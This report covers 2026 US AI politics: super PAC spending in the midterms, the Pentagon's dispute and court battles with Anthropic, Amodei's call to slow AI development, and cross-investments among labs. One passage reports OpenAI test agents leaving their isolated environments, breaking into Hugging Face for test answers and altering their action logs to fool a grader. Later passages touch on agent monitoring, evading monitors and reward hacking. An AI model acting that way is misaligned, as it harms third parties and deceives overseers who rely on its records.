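The two networks fought their most expensive battle over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future had reason to celebrate, since it wanted to frighten other legislators and could point to his defeat as an example. But it spent only about half as much as Public First, so its spending is unlikely to fully explain his loss. The attacks also angered OpenAI's staff, cost the network Brockman's second gift and led other donors to support Public First.

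Leading the Future then became cautious. Using federal records, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First.

Win rates like these mean little because they include many races that the candidate would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) challenges a similar claim by Fairshake that it succeeded in about 92% of its races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also backed many candidates in safe seats. In one of the few hard races it entered, two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from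 South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

Winning candidates may also disappoint their donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then endorsed the state AI rules the group opposes. Public First has firmer allies in Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California and will both enter Congress. They had shared the group's views for years before it helped them, so it did not have to persuade them.

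Musk spent over four times as much as both networks combined. Mesa notes in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (2026) that Musk had said in May 2025 he would do "a lot less" political spending. He then gave $486 million to Republican candidates and committees, nearly $200 million more than in 2024. Only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won, and his political committee had spent $640,000 on those two, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). At least $215 million went to support Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas, and Paxton got less than 43% of the vote. Musk said afterwards that he would probably spend less if he could do it again.

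These defeats don't prove that money is useless. Democrats gained at least 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate in a year when voters were angry about the economy and a war with Iran, and no donor could have reversed that. Money probably matters most where few people are paying attention, such as in a primary or a negotiation over one clause of a bill, so its effect would be hard to see in a Texas Senate race.

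### Does this amount to capture?

An industry captures a government when officials who should regulate it serve it instead. People who accuse the AI industry of this can point to the repeal of Biden's order, the export rules, Sacks's appointment and Stargate. But executives have often lost when voters, legislators or the president wanted something else, so any capture appears to be incomplete.

The clearest example is the fight over state AI laws. In May 2025 technology companies and their allies in the administration promoted a clause in a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The industry had more success in California in 2024, when OpenAI opposed a bill requiring safety tests, Conway lobbied against it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed a milder follow-up bill in 2025.

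After the companies' supporters lost the 99 to 1 vote in Congress, Trump signed an order that December directing his officials to challenge state AI laws in court. The supporters could continue their effort through the executive branch, where a few appointed people make the decisions. Joe Miller and Stephen Morris reported in a Financial Times article, which Al Bayan published in Arabic, that White House allies also worked to block AI safety bills in Republican-controlled states.

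AI companies had more trouble with local voters. Merchant (2026) reports in *A generative election* that Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres on 3 November 2026, and all but one went against the industry. Texas, which has more than a quarter of the country's planned data centre capacity, elected a governor who wants to pause new construction. These votes threaten the supply of data centres, which the companies need more than friendly speeches because even a model maker with plenty of money and chips needs somewhere to run the chips.

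The executives also disagree about what they want from government. Musk attacked Stargate, and Anthropic and Brockman funded opposing campaigns. A government can hardly obey an industry whose leaders make contradictory demands, but it can favour some of them over others. Trump has done so, and his Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026. Each executive therefore has a reason to keep Trump happy, which is nearly the reverse of the industry capturing the government.

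The charge is strongest where the industry only needs Congress not to act. A federal AI law needs a House majority, usually 60 Senate votes and the president's signature, so opponents can block it at any one of these stages. Leading the Future's spokesman made this point after the election when he reminded the winners about the 60 votes. The group can lose most of its hard races and still get much of what it paid for, as long as Congress remains divided. But a divided Congress doesn't stop states from passing their own AI laws, which is why the group cares so much about overriding those laws.

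Democrats have promised to use their new majorities to question Musk, Altman and Amodei under oath. The companies had expected this. According to Miller and Morris, Palantir and Meta hired lobbyists with closer ties to Democrats before the election, and OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader.

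## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon, which Trump has renamed the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. AI executives had usually approached the administration because they wanted something from it, but this time the administration made the demand, and Dario Amodei refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI agreed the same day to supply the Pentagon.

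### How Claude reached classified networks

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024 through contractors, including Thiel's Palantir. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote that Anthropic handed a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and that cloud companies and the Pentagon tested it. From then on, she wrote, Anthropic could not see what users asked the model, and could not change the model or shut it down.

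Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. They forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not monitor how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had to trust the Pentagon to comply. The Pentagon accepted these limits for about two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

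That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

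The same month, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir. An Anthropic executive asked a software contractor about Claude's role in an operation that press reports identify as Maduro's capture. Pentagon officials took the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere in a war. Anthropic disputes that it meant to signal disapproval, according to Scientific American, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection. The court record does not show what the executive asked.

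### Four days in February

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security.

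Amodei refused on Thursday in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both dangerous and essential. The two ideas are less contradictory than he suggested, since an unreliable supplier is more dangerous to an army that depends heavily on its tool. But Hegseth could not sensibly carry out both threats, because one would remove Claude from the Pentagon and the other would force Anthropic to keep providing it.

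Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The US government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and he argued that AI could combine these records into a full picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but that AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but by his account it had not accepted.

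The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the military had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, DW reported. If so, keeping the limits would have barely restricted the Pentagon. But Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by mass surveillance, because the purchases that worried Amodei are legal.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. He ordered the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

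### What the designation does

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws. Both let him keep a supplier's products out of sensitive Pentagon systems, but they define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Manipulate technology in a way that affects how it works |
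| Court that ruled on it | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 2026 | Lawful, September 2026 |

Hegseth's Friday post went much further than section 3252 permits. For example, section 3252 gives the defence secretary no power to stop a company that sews army uniforms from using Claude to write its advertisements, but under Hegseth's post, the company would have to drop Claude or lose the army as a customer. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the disputed contract was worth.

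Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that a manageable business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat. Anthropic, he said, had insisted on limits beyond those in the law, demanded an "approval role" in operations, used the talks for publicity, and questioned how the military used its product. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to exceed a limit.

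Michael's worry about such phone calls is reasonable, since no commander wants to call a company during a battle. But the calls were part of Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions, which the Pentagon could have turned down. Michael's behaviour also makes the memo hard to believe. On 4 March, two days after he called Anthropic a hostile party, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

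### OpenAI takes the contract

Altman's OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it shared both of Anthropic's limits and added a third, against automated high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scores. It said it signed because the military needed strong AI models and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the laboratories. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms, and it told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

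OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", a term Amodei had refused to accept. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. That may be true of the full contract, but the passages OpenAI published specify a dated version only for the directive on testing such weapons.

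OpenAI has a stronger case on enforcement. It runs its models on cloud servers under its own safety software, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved, so it has some chance of noticing misuse. Anthropic could not monitor Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, in this way. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its contract does not provide. That prevents its models from controlling a drone that has lost its connection, but it is a weaker safeguard for weapons that stay connected to a data centre.

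On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The ban covers the practice Amodei had described four days earlier. OpenAI says the change clarified existing principles. Amodei's public refusal, and the criticism of OpenAI that followed, probably helped bring about the change.

In a memo to his staff that soon leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said "straight up lies". He also blamed Anthropic's treatment partly on its failure to support Trump. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman responded indirectly, saying it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Altman's point about elected governments was fair, but it did not answer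 Amodei's complaint about the wording of the contract.

### Solidarity among rivals

Employees at rival companies supported Anthropic more firmly than their employers did. By 27 February, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter backing Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900.

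The signatories believed that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They thought this could work only if no company knew where the others stood. That is true if each company would rather refuse as long as the others do too. But a company that mainly wants the contract has more reason to accept once it learns that its rivals will refuse. OpenAI's leaders knew where Anthropic stood, because Amodei had published his answer the day before they signed.

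In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's then chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the Pentagon deal. Google still made its own deal with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported in May that about a thousand people had signed a protest letter, and quoted one observer who said organising had become harder because Google had closed many internal mailing lists.

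Google's staff had been more successful in 2018, when their protests helped persuade the company not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone images. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work. Staff can sometimes keep their employer out of a project, but that does little to stop the project if another company will take it.

Replacing Claude took much longer than signing a new contract. Hegseth told Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and on 5 March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. OpenAI had earlier stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready. Its deal with the Pentagon therefore ended most of Anthropic's bargaining power long before OpenAI's software could do all of Claude's work. Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products, and by about April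 the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using the company's new Mythos model.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges gave more weight to the Pentagon's choice of technology during an "active military conflict" than to one company's financial losses.

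On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law about saboteurs. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the Pentagon was using it. Lin also found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

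The Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon could therefore worry that a defence system relying on a future version might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the law covers "any person" and requires no bad motive. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, explains that this is why he thought both rulings could stand.

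The rulings are harder to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted. Lin attributed its actions to Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas attributed them to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. Katsas's explanation fits the decision to stop buying Claude well, but only Lin's explains why Hegseth told contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic that had nothing to do with the military.

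In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that contractors would now have to agree to the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled national security threats. Katsas's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI, which keeps "full discretion" over the safety software that runs with its models and can update it while the Pentagon is using them. That gives OpenAI more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI may be safe for now because the Pentagon accepted that arrangement, but a future secretary might not accept it.

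Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Leon Panetta, a former head of the CIA, supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch since 2018.

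As of early December 2026, the request is most likely still undecided, and there is no known settlement. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' defence work. The rest of the government is not barred from using Anthropic's products, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. After the September ruling, Michael said that soldiers would sleep better knowing that no private company could insert its opinions into the chain of command. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so if all of them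 imposed the same limits, their executives would in effect make national policy.

Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a more practical case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. This is a good reason to choose another supplier before a war starts, but a weaker reason to punish a company that stated its limits in its contract and repeatedly offered to help with a handover.

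Amodei agreed that the government makes military decisions. He claimed only the right to decide what his company sells, and said that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. Suppliers of ordinary goods often refuse customers, and a company that knows how its product fails has a particular duty to say so. His argument about surveillance goes further, because he objected to something Congress has chosen not to forbid. Many voters might agree with him, but he has no elected authority to fill gaps in the law.

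"All lawful uses" also leaves less to elected lawmakers than it seems to. Where Congress has set no rule, the Pentagon's own policies often determine what is acceptable, and the secretary who wants to use the technology can rewrite them. Congress could settle both questions by passing laws on autonomous weapons and on the purchase of Americans' data. Until it does, the limits depend on contracts that officials and executives negotiate in private. Hegseth got the clause he wanted from OpenAI. Amodei kept Anthropic's models from being sold on those terms but could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's.

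## The call of September 2026 to slow AI development, and the business ties among those who backed it

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking the whole AI industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it within two days. Altman and Amodei were agreeing in public that AI was advancing too fast, a little over six months after OpenAI accepted Pentagon terms that Anthropic had refused. Their companies and those of the other endorsers compete for customers and researchers, but some also rent computers to each other or own shares in each other. Critics therefore suspected that the leading companies wanted to protect their lead.

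### Why Amodei changed his mind

In 2023 Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have made much use of the delay. The models were too weak to act on their own or to deceive anyone in a serious way, and he compares studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

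He had become convinced over the summer that this time was running out. AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he thought this had made progress drastically faster. Anthropic soon reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and played some part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). People still led almost three-quarters of the work.

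He was also alarmed by an accident at OpenAI in July. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that OpenAI was testing whether an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. Several AI agents were supposed to work in separate, closed environments, but they found a shared software repository and used it to communicate. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in search of answers to the test. They then altered the records of their actions to fool the automated grader. Hugging Face was a victim of the break-in, although Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* calls the incident a joint project between the two companies.

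Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a period that begins in March 2027, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. This is the weakest part of his case because he gives no basis for the dates.

Many of his employees already held a similar view. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. Shortly before the essay appeared, two Anthropic employees resigned and publicly criticised the company. One of them, Jacob Coxon, warned that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able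 to control", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

### Evaluators, speed limits and China

Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety promises, watch how it trained its models and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did, and to give the evaluators desks, badges and laptops, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

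Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models, and he expected progress to "still seem fast".

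He also wants to keep China behind in AI. He backed tighter limits on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. It will be hard to persuade China's government to slow down while trying to widen the lead over it.

Verification is another problem. Amodei modelled his speed limit on SALT, the Cold War arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The New Indian Express objects that SALT capped missiles, which satellites could count, whereas a data centre training the next model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic could tell the difference, but China is unlikely to let any in.

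### What the others agreed to

Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" and linked it to his own July proposal for an industry body that would test the most capable models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

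Musk seems to have agreed to less than Amodei proposed. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would help against criminals who misuse released models but would do little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model it never releases to build the next one.

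Satya Nadella supported the evaluators, but repeated his June warning about control by a few firms. Jensen Huang was less impressed. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported him saying that a company should not release a product if it is not confident the product is safe. Like Musk's remark, his does not address the harm a model can do before its release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on a model OpenAI had not released.

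Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay, but on 29 September he signed a White House accord with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and, for OpenAI, Greg Brockman. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check this monitoring, and to have independent directors oversee it all. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord does not limit how fast companies build AI, which may be why Huang, whose company sells the chips, was willing to sign it.

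### What the companies did next

On 18 September Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as a safety evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The American Conservative writes that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion. This is probably a misreading of the same announcement, though Anthropic does fund Accenture's evaluations directly.

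On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter demanding that evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the leading AI companies. Accenture fits that rule poorly because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, fits it better because it pays for its own work. By 15 October, six of its employees had office space at Anthropic, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to these in public. Reuters reported a few days earlier that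 both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's original promise excellent but thinks neither company has fully kept it, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to hide.

There is little evidence that anyone slowed down. According to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express, OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in September. But the pause followed an accident at OpenAI and came before Amodei's essay. Both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in November.

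That month METR also published a study that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Much of that year came before the essay, so the finding does not show that Amodei broke his word, though it gives no sign of a slowdown either. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He admitted that the company had redacted a lot, and argued that explaining the acceleration would show others how to speed up.

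Altman told Fortune on the day the essay came out that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public in 2026, given the concerns about safety. He was probably giving up little. His finance chief had told employees a month earlier that a sale could come as early as 2027, so OpenAI might well not have gone public in 2026 anyway. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November.

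### How to measure the pace

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) took the argument further by outlining a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and a controlled pace of progress. Amodei still thought stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He also acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since a leading company has more power to make others copy its safety practices but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

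Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it, and in September Anthropic had proposed tracking three things: how much AI research the AI itself does, how well the company supervises its AI agents, and how it divides its compute between safety and everything else. Its systems had reviewed more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. This low rate is hard to interpret because it could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss problems.

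OpenAI's Pachocki proposed a simpler rule that would bar companies from training any model whose pretraining loss, the prediction error that the scaling laws track, fell below an agreed number.

On 4 December Kaplan answered him in an Anthropic paper, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his main figures. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at tasks. This can make the model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Three of OpenAI's older models all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. Another, GPT-4.5, had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit barring losses below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

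Kaplan added that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. The agents at OpenAI had behaved in a similar way. Kaplan preferred to combine several measures, including capability tests, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

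His figures make a strong case against Pachocki's limit and also show a weakness in existing rules. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, the threshold in both Biden's repealed order and California's AI safety law. The drawback of Kaplan's alternative is that companies can argue for months about what a bundle of tests means, whereas an auditor can check a single number in an afternoon.

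### Contracts among the rivals

Musk had been a vocal critic of Anthropic. By the time he endorsed Amodei's essay, Anthropic had become a major customer of his data centres.

Musk's AI company, xAI, raised $20 billion in January 2026 and joined SpaceX in February, in a share deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX went public in June. It now makes Grok and also earns money from rockets, satellite internet and renting computers to a competitor.

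| Date | Deal | Sum or size |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2023 | Amazon invests in Anthropic | Up to $33 billion |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia agree to invest in Anthropic | Up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion |
| November 2025 | Anthropic agrees to buy computing from Microsoft | $30 billion |
| January 2026 | Nvidia and others invest in xAI | $20 billion in all |
| February 2026 | SpaceX takes over xAI | $250 billion in shares |
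| February 2026 | Thiel's Founders Fund, the Emirati fund MGX and others invest in Anthropic | $30 billion in all |
| April 2026 | Google invests more in Anthropic | $10 billion, and $30 billion more if Anthropic meets targets |
| 2026 | Nvidia invests in Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence | $5 billion |
| By September 2026 | Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from Musk's company | Major customer |

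These sums have grown fast. In 2023, Amazon first promised Anthropic up to $4 billion and Google promised it $2 billion, according to a 2024 French article, *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*.

Several investors have also bought shares in more than one laboratory. Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Founders Fund was an early investor in SpaceX and DeepMind and bought OpenAI shares in 2023. Sheikh Tahnoon's MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. An investor with shares in three laboratories gains little when one takes customers from another, so such investors have less reason to want fierce competition.

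The contracts can also work against a slowdown. A company that has promised to buy $30 billion of computing must sell enough to pay for it, and better models bring in more sales. If Anthropic trained fewer models, it might rent less computing from Musk, which gives him a reason to oppose a slowdown. But as a competitor, he also has a reason to favour one. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, told Bloomberg in an earlier interview that he "80%" suspected Musk of having called for a slowdown so that he could catch up.

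### The charge of a cartel

The American Conservative argues that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to limit what they sell, or to fix its price, so that all of them earn more. It says that only large companies can afford heavy regulation, so the rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run, and of wanting to concentrate power in Anthropic. However, The American Conservative notes that Amodei did not mention open-source models.

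In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a more careful objection. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and he does not think the industry should police itself.

Anthropic had answered the point about small companies in August, in a post on X archived by The Code. It cited California's AI safety law, which exempts companies below $500 million in revenue, and said it wanted to restrain only the best models and leave those catching up alone, which would hurt the leaders' business. Such a plan would help the leaders' challengers, which a cartel would not normally do. In his September essay, however, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give the leading companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is hard to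 reconcile with the August claim that the plan would hurt their business.

Critics also question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative says METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Both statements can be true. METR's November report embarrassed Anthropic two weeks before the company's listing, which is reasonable evidence that these ties do not control what METR publishes.

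US antitrust law is the main legal obstacle to a joint slowdown. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might forbid one. The law generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit production, and it can also apply to agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that said it had banned competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public.

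Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let the companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman replied that they did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The two were partly talking about different things. Each company can admit evaluators or delay a model by itself, and all of them can ask Congress for a law, but a private agreement to release models more slowly would be risky. No such agreement is known yet, so the charge of a cartel is a warning about what the companies might do with a waiver.

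### Can one company slow down alone?

The usual answer to the critics is that a company slowing down alone lets less careful rivals set the pace, which is the reason Anthropic gave in February when it dropped its promise to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which all the laboratories would be safer if they all slowed down, but any that did so alone would lose ground.

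How much an agreement would help depends on what the companies want. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of such races from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, both sides would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. Evaluators could solve that problem by showing each side what the other is doing. In another version, both sides race because victory seems worth almost any risk, and better information would not change their behavior. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", a belief that makes the second version more likely.

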